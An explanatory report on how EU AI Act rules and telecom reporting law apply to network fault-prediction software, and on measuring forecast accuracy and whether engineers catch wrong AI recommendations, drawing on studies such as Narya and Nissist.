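Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property. To qualify, a system must also be one that the infrastructure can function without. One example in the recital is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. Software used only for cybersecurity does not qualify.

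The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May. The draft limits this category to operators that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. These can include operators of public telecom networks, data centres, cloud services and internet exchange points. The Commission suggests that an operator that wants to keep its status confidential can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchase contract.

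The draft excludes software that only improves service quality or efficiency, and gives trouble-ticket management, network optimisation and forecasts of network load as examples. It doesn't discuss forecasts of port failures, but the same reasoning should usually apply. If a port fails, 1,200 customers may lose their broadband, but nobody is hurt and the building is undamaged. Applied to a critical operator, the draft suggests these results:

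| What the software does | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks optical ports by risk of failure | Not high-risk | A failure interrupts service without physical harm |
| Moves traffic off a suspect link | Probably not high-risk | It maintains service |
| Disconnects data-centre batteries that are about to overheat | Probably high-risk | It directly prevents a fire |
| Controls a data centre's fire alarms | High-risk | The Commission gives this example |
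| Detects dangerous wear in a telecom mast | Unclear | The draft's statements on maintenance conflict |

A product can also be high-risk for reasons unrelated to critical infrastructure. Annex III covers software that evaluates workers' performance or assigns them tasks based on their personal behaviour. A fault-prediction product that assigns jobs to technicians based on how quickly each one works could therefore be high-risk even if its forecasts are not. AI built into radio equipment may fall under the Act's rules on product safety.

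### Unsettled points

Predictive maintenance software is the most obvious case that is difficult to classify. One paragraph of the European Commission's draft counts software as a safety component if it detects worn parts whose neglect could directly lead to physical harm. A road-traffic example excludes predictive maintenance software because it is only one precaution among several. Software that detects corrosion in a telecom mast could fit either description. The result may depend on whether engineers also inspect the mast regularly, since the draft takes account of backup systems that could prevent the harm.

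The effect of human involvement on a system's classification is also not entirely clear. According to the draft, human involvement doesn't change whether a use falls within Annex III, so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding an approval button. Yet the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, partly relies on human involvement in its example of software that predicts power outages and warns a grid control centre, where operators can switch loads. The Service Desk treats the software as outside the high-risk class because it is one precaution among several, it doesn't act by itself, and a false warning doesn't cause an outage.

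A forecast sent to a NOC is very similar to that warning. A closed loop that moves traffic is less similar because, unlike the warning, it acts by itself, and a wrong move can cause an outage. The loop may still be outside the class because it has no direct link to physical harm, but the grid example supports that conclusion much less strongly than it does for the forecast.

It is harder to decide whether fault prediction software is a safety component when emergency calls depend on the network. In July 2026, after the Commission had published its draft, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component can qualify because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or because its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under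 the EU AI Act*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the test based on failure can include software that seems unrelated to safety.

If a faulty rerouting system cut a city off from the emergency number, someone could die, which favours treating the system as a safety component. But the draft's section on critical infrastructure focuses on physical integrity and places network optimisation outside the class. The amendment's introduction also excludes systems intended only for purposes such as automation or service efficiency, although this exclusion appears in its explanation of what counts as a safety function, not in its discussion of the consequences of failure.

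In the general part of its guidance, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An operator whose software can interrupt emergency calls should take legal advice rather than rely on the draft's examples, and should check whether the Commission has adopted a final version.

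### The exception in Article 6(3)

Software with a use listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk class if it performs only one of four limited kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate records
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of human decisions
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

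The exception is unlikely to apply to a fault predictor that is otherwise high-risk. The European Commission considers scoring and ranking to be more than a narrow procedural task, and a specific recommendation to be more than a preparatory task. Splitting the product into modules doesn't make the exception apply either. If one module sorts battery readings, another predicts overheating and a third disconnects the battery, the Commission would assess them together.

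The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the decision and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The exception never covers software that profiles individuals.

### Turning Article 14 into interface requirements

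Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table applies its five requirements to the software that disconnects batteries:

| What staff must be able to do | What the battery software could provide |
|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | A list of the battery types it covers, its record for each, and a warning when a sensor stops reporting |
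| Stay aware of automation bias | The temperature readings beside each recommendation, and the share of past warnings that were false |
| Interpret the output correctly | A statement such as "20% chance of overheating within six hours" |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A reject control, and a manual way to disconnect or reconnect a battery |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A stop control that ends automatic switching and leaves the fire alarm running |

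Article 14 requires oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every action. A closed loop can therefore comply if people can monitor it and intervene. For a battery that can catch fire within seconds, waiting for approval could make the system less safe.

Meeting the "safe state" requirement takes some engineering. Disconnecting the battery removes the fire risk but leaves the site without backup power. The designer has to choose a safe state for each stage of the action and test that the stop control puts the system in that state.

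Article 14 also requires a design that helps people remain aware that they may rely too much on the software, but it sets no minimum share of the software's errors that operators must catch. A paragraph in the manual might count towards compliance without making operators better at spotting false warnings.

### The operator's duties under Article 26

The Act calls an organisation that uses a high-risk system a deployer. An operator that buys such a system is normally its deployer, and one that develops a system for its own use is both provider and deployer. An operator can also become a provider by using software for a purpose other than the one it was bought for, which could happen if it connected an ordinary temperature forecaster to a fire-suppression system.

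Under Article 26, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
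- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace

Authority is the item a NOC could most easily get wrong. If only a tier 2 engineer may reject a recommendation and the night shift has only tier 1 staff, nobody on duty can exercise the oversight the operator has assigned. The duty on input data matters when equipment changes, because a model trained on the old type of battery may not work on a new one.

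Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" probably excludes many outages that engineers can repair, although telecom law may still require a report.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those in Articles 14 and 26, will apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in regulated products, such as some radio equipment, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates don't depend on when the standards appear. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as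 unchanged.

The high-risk duties that take effect in December 2027 don't apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. If a provider puts a battery system on the market in June 2027 and leaves its design alone, the system is exempt, as are further units of that model sold in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining a model every month would count as a significant change, so operators should ask suppliers which updates they would treat as one.

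Article 4 of the Act already applies to ordinary fault-prediction software. It requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it. The July amendment made clear that they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. A NOC could sensibly meet this duty by training staff on what the forecasts mean and how often they are wrong.

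### Telecom rules that apply with or without AI

Telecom operators also have legal duties to keep their networks running and report serious failures. The following examples give the main reporting rules as they stood in 2025:

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NIS2 Directive, through national laws | Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021 | Part 4 of the Federal Communications Commission's rules |
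| What operators report | Significant incidents | Compromises with a significant effect on a network or service | Outages above set thresholds |
| First report | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | As soon as reasonably practicable | Usually within 120 minutes of discovery |
| Later reports | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final report a month after that notification | According to guidance from the regulator, Ofcom | Usually within 72 hours of discovery, then a final report within 30 days |

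NIS2 requires operators to manage risks to their networks from accidents and equipment failures as well as attacks. Senior management must approve the measures, which must cover incident handling, backups and recovery. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that proposed changes to NIS2 were still under negotiation after the AI amendments became law. Operators therefore need to check the current national rules.

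The UK's Communications Act requires providers to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises", and to prepare for them. The term includes anything that compromises a network's availability or performance, so a faulty automatic reroute that takes a region offline could count, even if no attacker was involved.

In the US, a common threshold for telephone outages is at least 30 minutes and 900,000 potentially affected user minutes. An outage that affects 20,000 users for 45 minutes reaches it exactly:

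20,000 × 45 = 900,000 user minutes

Other thresholds cover emergency calls and certain important facilities.

A forecast alone doesn't start any of these reporting deadlines, because nothing has gone wrong yet. NIS2 allows operators to report near misses voluntarily, which could include a failure they prevented after a forecast. When an outage occurs, automation can make the deadlines harder to meet. If a closed loop detects a failure, moves the traffic and closes its own ticket, two hours may pass before a person learns that customers lost service. The software should therefore compare each outage with the legal thresholds and alert someone who can file the report.

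### Binding law and voluntary standards

Regulators, advisory councils and industry bodies publish much more advice than legislators turn into law. In the US, the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council advises the Federal Communications Commission on good practice. Its recommendations don't bind operators unless the Commission or another authority turns them into rules.

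In the UK, the government's telecom security code of practice is guidance, and departing from it is not automatically a breach of the law. But Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant, so an operator that chooses another method should be ready to justify it. Ofcom's separate 2024 resilience guidance recommends automatic failover at important points in the network. An operator that required human approval each time could find that hard to justify.

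European harmonised standards are voluntary too, but authorities presume that a system built to one meets the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Providers therefore could not rely on this presumption for human oversight.

3GPP specifications and TM Forum's autonomy levels have no comparable effect under the Act. A network's autonomy level, high or low, doesn't determine whether it is high-risk. A contract can still bind the companies that sign it to an industry standard. An operator writing requirements for a fault-prediction system should record whether each one comes from a law, a contract or advice, so that nobody later mistakes a legally required stop control for an optional feature and removes it.

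## Measuring forecasts when operators act on them

An operator deciding whether to give its software more authority needs to know how often the forecasts are right. This is harder to measure once staff act on them. If a technician replaces a laser that was predicted to fail and the link keeps working, the telemetry looks the same whether the old laser was about to fail or was healthy.

### Counting the links that stayed quiet

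Suppose technicians act on 150 forecasts, and nine of the links fail anyway within the forecast period. The forecasts' precision depends on how the operator counts the other 141:

| How the operator counts the 141 quiet links | Correct forecasts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| As prevented failures | 150 of 150 | 100% |
| As false alarms | 9 of 150 | 6% |

If every flagged link that stays quiet counts as a prevented failure, a forecast is scored as correct whether or not the link fails. Counting those links as false alarms instead lowers the software's measured precision whenever a repair prevents a failure. If the technicians had fixed all 150 links perfectly, its precision would have been zero. Leaving out the forecasts that staff acted on doesn't help much either, since the ones they ignored were probably the least convincing.

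The same mistakes get into the data that developers use to retrain the model. Suppose technicians clean every connector that shows a certain rise in reflected light, and the operator records the links as healthy. The retrained model learns to treat the rise as harmless, so technicians stop cleaning those connectors and the failures return. If the operator instead records all the links as failed, the retrained model learns to repeat the old model's false alarms.

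### Five sources of evidence

Operators have several ways to find out more about their forecasts:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Whether the software would have flagged past failures | Whether anyone could have prevented them |
| Shadow mode | Precision, recall and lead time on live data | What acting on the forecasts would do |
| Inspection of removed parts | Whether a part had the suspected fault | Whether it would have failed in the forecast period |
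| Staged introduction | Whether failures fall where the system is in use | Which forecasts were right |
| Randomised hold-out group | How often forecasts are right, and what acting on them achieves | How many failures had no forecast |

Hu and colleagues tested CableMon by historical replay. They counted a detected fault as correct if a customer's ticket arrived while the fault lasted. To estimate the benefit, they assumed that a technician sent at the start of the fault would have prevented the ticket, although technicians sometimes arrive late or repair the wrong thing.

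Replay scores can also be misleading. Software that reported a fault for the entire test period would have scored 100% for both accuracy and coverage. Hu and colleagues therefore also compared the rate of customer complaints during detected faults with the overall rate. The ratio was 3.55 for CableMon and 0.98 for the provider's existing tool, so customers complained no more often than usual when the existing tool reported a fault. Its reported faults coincided with a quarter of the tickets because it was reporting a fault about a quarter of the time.

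In shadow mode, the predictor runs but nobody acts on its forecasts, so the operator can see what happens after each one. The forecasts have to stay hidden from staff in the network operations center (NOC), who would otherwise reasonably act on a worrying one. The main difficulty is that failures are rare. *Outage-Watch* (2023) reports a two-month live deployment of an outage predictor in which only three outages were predictable, so each outage accounted for 33 percentage points of recall. Shadow mode also lets failures happen that the operator might have prevented by acting on a correct forecast.

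**Inspection of removed parts.** Microsoft used inspections to check some of the fault forecasts from its cloud system Narya that were not followed by a failure. In *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) counted a forecast as correct if diagnosis confirmed the suspected fault, whether the machine had failed or Narya had acted in time. By this measure, precision was 79% and recall was 51%.

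A confirmed fault is weaker evidence for a forecast than an actual failure, because a worn laser might have lasted another year. A part can also pass its test after removal if the fault was intermittent or came from heat in the cabinet. Inspectors who know the forecast may look harder for the predicted fault, so an operator can mix in parts from healthy links without telling them which are which. If 60% of the suspect connectors are dirty but so are 35% of the healthy ones, dirt is a weak predictor of which links will fail.

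In a **staged introduction**, the operator introduces the system in one region after another, in random order, and compares each region with the regions that don't have it yet. This is better than comparing failures before and after the introduction, because other things change over the same period. In the middle of 2020, a firmware update made one of Narya's rules flag many more machines, including healthy ones. Narya's estimated benefit jumped only because the old procedure it was compared with would have handled those false alarms badly. Levy and colleagues had to correct the figure.

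A small pilot may have too few failures to show whether fault prediction helps. According to *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020), Azure had about ten interruptions per 100 years of virtual-machine running time. At that rate, a physical machine that hosts ten virtual machines for ten days would average 0.027 interruptions, and an operator would need about 365 such machines to expect ten interruptions in the same period. A telecom operator that tries fault-prediction software at one exchange could similarly go months without a failure, with or without the software.

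### Running a hold-out group

In a hold-out trial, the software makes its forecasts as usual, and a random draw decides which ones staff act on. Staff still respond to real alarms on the held-out links. Several details of Narya's experiments would also matter in a network trial:

- **Repeated forecasts.** A machine stayed in the same group if Narya flagged it again. Otherwise, one failing machine could have counted in both groups.
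- **Starting the count.** Levy and colleagues counted interruptions from the moment of the decision. If a network operator counted from the repair, it would leave out links that failed while waiting for a technician, which would make the repairs look better than they were.
- **Harm elsewhere.** When Narya moved virtual machines to another host, the researchers also counted interruptions there. A network operator that moves traffic should count failures on the backup path.

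Links that share a cable should go into the same group, since they may fail together and a repair to one can affect the others.

### A worked trial

Suppose an operator has 200 comparable forecasts and draws 50 at random to hold out. The results for the other 150 are those from the earlier example:

| | Action | Hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 150 | 50 |
| Failures | 9 | 20 |
| Failure rate | 6% | 40% |

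Without action, the 150 links would probably have failed at the same rate as the held-out ones:

expected failures = 150 × 0.40 = 60

prevented failures = 60 − 9 = 51

actions per prevented failure = 150 / 51 ≈ 3

The precision of these forecasts is therefore about 40%, rather than 100% or 6%. The held-out links are also sound training data. They represent all 200 forecasts, so when developers retrain the model, they can leave out the links that technicians repaired and count each held-out link four times.

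The estimate of 51 is uncertain because the hold-out group is small. The failure rates differ by 34 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 150 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 50) ≈ 0.072

A 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either side, from 20 to 48 points. With the earlier figures of $300 for a visit and $1,500 in avoidable losses, the results are:

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
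|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented failures | 30 | 51 | 72 |
| Actions per prevented failure | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Losses avoided | $45,000 | $76,500 | $108,000 |
| Cost of 150 visits | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| **Net gain** | **$0** | **$31,500** | **$63,000** |

The visits probably save more than they cost, but at the low end of the estimate they only break even. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 held-out forecasts. Holding out 100 of the 200 would narrow the margin of error from 14 percentage points to about 11, but about 17 more links would fail.

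The table still leaves out damage that repairs cause to other equipment, although the nine failures include any repaired link that a technician broke. Suppose the visits also cut off 12 neighbouring ports, at a cost of $1,500 each. That takes $18,000 off every column, which reduces the best estimate to $13,500 and turns the low end into a loss.

Preventive action can cause more interruptions than it prevents. When a cloud server is predicted to have a memory failure, software tries to move its virtual machines elsewhere without interrupting them, but some moves require a shutdown. *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (2024) shows that interruptions increase if the share of moves that need a shutdown is higher than the precision of the forecasts. For example, with 1,000 virtual machines on suspect servers and a precision of 10%, failures would interrupt about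 100 of them if none were moved. If 15% of the moves need a shutdown, moving them all interrupts 150.

### When an operator can't withhold action

In the worked trial, holding out 50 forecasts led to about 17 failures that repairs would have prevented. That may be acceptable for links with a working backup path, but not for a battery that may catch fire, a link that carries emergency calls or the only fibre to a village. The operator should exclude such cases before the draw, and the results then don't apply to them.

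A trial should also have a planned end. If early results clearly favour repairs, continuing to withhold them is hard to defend. The operator should decide in advance when to check the results, because a team that checks every day and stops at the first favourable difference will tend to overestimate the benefit.

Where doing nothing is unacceptable, an operator has other options:

- **Compare two actions.** A random draw decides between cleaning a connector and replacing it. The result shows which works better, but not whether either was necessary.
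- **Vary the delay.** With a week of lead time, some links get a visit today and others in three days. Failures during those three days give some evidence about the forecasts.
- **Move the traffic and watch the link.** Customers use the backup path while the suspect link stays switched on. If it fails, the forecast was right and nobody lost service, although an idle link may behave differently from a busy one.
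- **Use the limits of the crew.** In the earlier example with 90 forecasts and 66 visits, 24 links had to go without a visit anyway. The operator can draw lots among the forecasts near the cut-off, and the result will apply to forecasts of similar risk.

Causal inference can also use past records to estimate the effect of an action, by comparing similar cases that were treated differently. *Deoxys* (2024) describes a causal inference engine for choosing how to deal with unhealthy cloud machines, where finding the root cause can take hours or days. The estimates can be wrong when engineers acted on information missing from the records. For example, if they repaired the links that sounded worst over the phone, repaired links might fail more often than the rest even though the repairs worked.

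### Microsoft's Narya

Microsoft introduced Narya in its Azure cloud in June 2019 to protect customers' virtual machines (software computers that share physical hosts). Narya predicted host failures with 51 expert-written rules and a machine-learning model that forecast failures up to seven days ahead. The model's median lead time was about two and a half days.

Before Narya, Azure handled every predicted failure the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the host, tried to move the existing ones while they kept running, waited seven days, forced off any that remained and sent the host for repair. Narya instead assigned hosts at random to different actions, which in some experiments included doing nothing. It then adopted the action that led to significantly fewer interruptions. In later experiments, an algorithm gradually shifted more hosts to the action that was doing better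 while still trying the others.

Levy and colleagues reported that, after 15 months in production, Narya had reduced interruptions by 26% compared with the old procedure. The monthly reductions were mostly between 20% and 40%. They estimated that always choosing the best action would have reduced interruptions by 35%. These percentages cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targeted, and they don't compare Narya with doing nothing.

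In one experiment, moving virtual machines off hosts with a disk controller error initially made little difference compared with doing nothing, because many disks were already too damaged for the move to work. The move had looked like an obvious choice because 85% of hosts with this error in past data had failed within seven days. A significant benefit appeared only after months, and it came mostly from the hosts no longer receiving new virtual machines. The researchers then tried restarting the host's operating system, which had worked in a few offline tests, but all 51 attempts failed.

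In another experiment, the preventive action itself caused some of the harm. For one type of storage error, Narya returned hosts to normal use after the waiting period instead of forcing off the remaining virtual machines. After Azure adopted this everywhere, interruptions linked to the error fell by half.

Even at Azure's scale, the experiments took a median of about 30 days to reach a result, and as long as 140 days. A telecom operator with fewer failures should expect to wait longer. Its preventive actions also differ from those in a cloud. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* separates direct evidence from evidence transferred from other fields, so that nobody reports a borrowed principle as proven. For networks, Narya's results are transferred evidence, so operators can copy its experimental method but can't assume they will get the same 26%.

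Azure has since replaced Narya with a broader system that became operational in 2024. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, a blog post by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, credits the new system with cutting reboots by more than 36%. The system uses randomised experiments, but the post doesn't give the baseline for this figure.

### Later trials on networks

No telecom operator appears to have published a comparable randomised trial by November 2026. Baidu's test of its system for optical links comes closest in scale. Su and colleagues compared the system's forecasts with those of the company's earlier software. They also report that fault events fell by more than 60%, but they describe no comparison group for that result. The reduction grew over the ten-week test, perhaps because the system was learning, as the researchers believe, or because engineers were working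 through a backlog of weak links.

Other operators are at an earlier stage. TelcoTitans reported on a trial in which the fibre company CityFibre worked with internet providers on automated repair of existing faults. Predictive maintenance was still on the company's roadmap.

### Grading the evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence about operations software from E0 to E4. The examples below apply their definitions to systems described earlier, and only the grade for Narya is their own:

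| Grade | Setting | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A concept or untested proposal | That the design is feasible | Ciena's safeguard |
| E1 | Public or constructed test data, including deliberate faults | How accurate the system is compared with others | MILD |
| E2 | Replay of past production data | Accuracy on realistic data, with hindsight | CableMon |
| E3 | A deployment, shadow run or user study | That people use it, but not that outcomes improved | Baidu's system |
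| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Effects on recovery, including harm | Narya |

The grade applies only to the part that researchers evaluated. If a company uses software to collect data in its live network but tests the diagnoses on old incidents, the diagnoses get E2. Narya was the only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found in the work they reviewed.

The grades describe the type of test, not its size or relevance. A controlled trial with only three failures could be graded E4 but be nearly worthless. For an operator that only wants to know how often its forecasts are right, a long shadow run on its own network (E3) would be more useful than an E4 result from another operator's cloud.

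A claim of "60% fewer outages" needs a comparison group to be rated E4. Without one, the fall could have other, ordinary explanations. Companies often buy fault-prediction software after an unusually bad period, and the next few months would probably have been better anyway. Old equipment may have reached its scheduled replacement date, or staff may have started recording small faults differently. Baidu's figure is E3 because it lacks a comparison group, and so is Azure's 36%, judged on the blog post alone.

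Suppliers also often claim faster repairs. Advanced Television's *OpenVault’s Vantage PNM helps broadband operators reduce MTTR, improve QoE* (2026) reports that the US company's maintenance software shortens the mean time to repair. TV Technology's *OpenVault Reports Promising Results by Operators Using AI-Powered Vantage PNM* reports that early users had better alerts, higher fix rates and fewer repeat visits. Results from early deployments are E3 at most unless the operators ran a controlled comparison.

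Mean time to repair is a particularly poor measure of fault prediction, because forecasts change which repairs go into the average. Suppose an operator repairs 100 faults a month, taking six hours each. Its new software finds another 100 minor problems, which take one hour each:

(100 × 6 + 100 × 1) / 200 = 3.5 hours

The average has fallen by 42%, although no customer got service back any sooner. But if the software prevents the 50 faults that are quickest to repair, the average for the rest will rise even though customers are better off. Comparing total hours of lost service per 1,000 customers between the action and hold-out groups would avoid both problems.

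## Testing whether operators catch wrong recommendations

An operator may know how often its software is right without knowing whether its engineers would stop a wrong recommendation. It can't find this out from approval records, because an engineer can approve a recommendation without looking at the evidence.

### What an approval record leaves out

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Engineers reject 50, including 30 of the wrong ones:

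| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| Rejected | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The approval record contains only the last column, which gives an acceptance rate of 95%. The rate would be the same if engineers had rejected 50 recommendations at random. To fill in the other columns, someone has to find out which recommendations were wrong:

catch rate = 30 / 100 = 30%

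wrongful rejection = 20 / 900 ≈ 2%

errors among accepted recommendations = 70 / 950 ≈ 7%

With no review, 10% of the actions would have been wrong, so 1,000 human decisions cut the error rate by only about three percentage points. The engineers have some ability to spot errors, since a random 50 recommendations would have included about five wrong ones. But if each review takes five minutes, they spend almost three hours for every error they catch.

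### What to measure

Six measures give a fuller picture:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of wrong recommendations that engineers reject or correct | Obvious errors raise it |
| Wrongful rejection | Share of right recommendations that engineers reject | Some rejections have other reasons, such as a lack of technicians |
| Decision time | Time from opening a recommendation to deciding | An expert may be fast and careful |
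| Escalation | Share of right and of wrong recommendations passed to a senior engineer | Staff may escalate to avoid blame |
| Successful reversal | Share of wrong actions undone before they exceed a set limit on harm | There may be too few cases to judge |
| Workload | Decisions per hour, and engineers' own ratings of effort | An average hides bursts |

An escalated error counts as caught only if the senior engineer rejects it. Zhao and colleagues list a short review time as a warning sign of automation bias. A short time is a reason to investigate, since the reviewer could be an expert or could be someone who isn't reading.

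The catch rate means little without the wrongful rejection rate, because an engineer who rejected everything would catch every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones and their willingness to reject when in doubt. Under its standard assumptions, the engineers in the example could catch about 58% of the errors without any improvement in ability if they were willing to reject 10% of the right recommendations. They would stop 28 more wrong actions and refuse 70 more right ones. This trade is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than 2.5 times as much harm as refusing a right one.

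*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they overlook a problem that the aid didn't flag. Catch rates measure only errors of commission, so a test should also include some failures that the software didn't forecast.

### A test with replayed incidents

An operator can run most of the test on past incidents, away from the live network:

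1. Choose incidents whose cause technicians confirmed, and leave out any that the participants worked on.
2. Show only what an engineer could have seen at the time.
3. Include wrong recommendations that the software really made, and write others to cover dangerous errors that have not happened yet.
4. Give each engineer every incident once, some with the software's recommendation and some without. Swap the two sets for half the engineers, so that each incident appears equally often both ways.
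5. Run the software alone on the same incidents.
6. Ask reviewers who don't know which condition each answer came from to score the final actions.

Researchers have already built tests for software working alone. *CTBench* (2026) tests AI agents on telecom faults by replaying recorded outputs from network commands, and the agents were far from reliable. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (2025) provides an open framework and more than 900 records of agents' reasoning, which could supply realistic mistakes for engineers to judge. CTBench's agents can't change a device's state, and engineers working from a replay couldn't either, so measuring whether they can reverse a wrong action requires a laboratory network.

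The test needs all three conditions because a good catch rate doesn't show that combining engineers and software is worthwhile. In the worked example, the software alone is right 90% of the time. With review, the result can't exceed 93%, even if engineers find the correct action every time they reject a recommendation. The software therefore helps if the engineers would be right 80% of the time on their own, but they would do better without it if they would be right 95% of the time.

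**Severity.** The operator should report the catch rate separately for each level of severity, because engineers can catch the same share of errors but prevent very different amounts of harm. Suppose 90 of the 100 wrong recommendations would each cause $200 of harm and the other ten would each cause $10,000. Engineers who catch 29 minor errors and one severe one have a catch rate of 30% and prevent 13% of the total harm. Engineers who catch 20 minor errors and all ten severe ones have the same catch rate but prevent 88% of the harm.

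The test should include night shifts, handovers and bursts of requests, because a quiet afternoon session is a poor substitute for working while alarms arrive. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw advice from an AI system. In about 7% of assessments, they abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice. This rate was about the same with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger under pressure, which a test that only counted errors would have missed.

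If engineers catch 30% of 100 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is roughly 21% to 39%. With 20 wrong recommendations, it is about 10% to 50%. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 50% requires about 90 wrong recommendations for each version of the display, or nine per engineer with ten engineers. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each engineer must judge 90 cases per version, which takes 15 hours at ten minutes a case. Making three in ten wrong cuts this to five hours, but engineers who notice will check more carefully than they do at work. The test actually needs more than 90 wrong recommendations per version, because nine decisions by one engineer are less informative than nine by different people.

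### Planting errors in live work

Engineers behave differently when they know they are being tested, so a network operator may want to plant wrong recommendations among real ones. The immediate danger is that someone approves a planted recommendation and the system carries it out. The software must block the planted action even if someone approves it, and the network operator should test the block in a laboratory first.

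Planted errors take time away from real faults, so a supervisor who can see which cases are planted should cancel them if an outage begins. Over time, engineers may also start to dismiss strange but genuine warnings as tests. Revealing each planted error right after the engineer's decision reduces this risk. The system should label planted cases in its records so that developers don't use them to retrain the model or calculate its accuracy.

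Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, engineers have a reason to reject or escalate anything doubtful, and the test then measures their fear of being caught. Planted errors suit recommendations with a day or more of lead time, such as site visits. A simulator is safer for emergency-call links or forecasts that give two minutes' warning.

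### Microsoft's study of Nissist

In *Nissist*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the troubleshooting software of that name with 20 on-call engineers at Microsoft, ranging from new hires to experienced staff. The software draws on troubleshooting guides and records of past incidents, and it passes the steps it can't carry out to the engineer. The study is early by the standards of AI systems and concerns cloud services rather than telecom networks.

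Each engineer handled five incidents, some with Nissist and some manually, in a session of 30 minutes to an hour. The researchers assigned the incidents so that each had an equal number of Nissist and manual attempts. They classed incidents as simple or hard from past records, although even the simple ones were beyond Microsoft's existing automation:

| | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
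| Resolved without human intervention | 77.19% | 52.63% |
| Steps that needed human intervention | 11.28% | 15.79% |
| Average number of turns | 2.56 | 5.74 |
| Reduction in time compared with manual work | 98.93% | 94.85% |

A reduction of 98.93% would turn an hour's work into about 39 seconds. An and colleagues don't report the times themselves, margins of error or separate results for new and experienced engineers. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the design. If the twenty engineers were split equally, there would be ten Nissist attempts per incident, but no multiple of ten up to 40 attempts can produce 77.19% or 52.63%. The percentages do match 44 successes in 57 attempts and 20 in 38, so the researchers may have counted a different set of attempts from the one they describe.

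The study gives some evidence that the software can speed up work on documented incidents. It did not plant wrong suggestions, and it does not report a catch rate, wrongful rejections or reversals. Its main measure of success was resolving an incident without human intervention, so an engineer who stepped in to prevent a mistake would have lowered the score. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the user study unusual in this field. *AutoTSG* (2022), an earlier Microsoft project, interviewed ten on-call engineers for about 15 minutes each, mainly about whether automating the guides would be useful.

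### Studies with engineers in 2025 and 2026

The closest study of network engineers comes from a trade show in Japan. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running ShowNet, a demonstration network of about 700 devices, in May and June 2025. The chatbot could search design documents, read tickets and run commands on devices. The researchers disabled configuration changes so it couldn't disrupt the network.

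Engineers could rate each reply as helpful or faulty:

| | Ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 389 | 68.1% |
| NOC members | 125 | 71.2% |
| Junior engineers | 232 | 69.8% |
| Vendor specialists | 32 | 43.8% |
| Troubleshooting replies | 46 | 58.7% |

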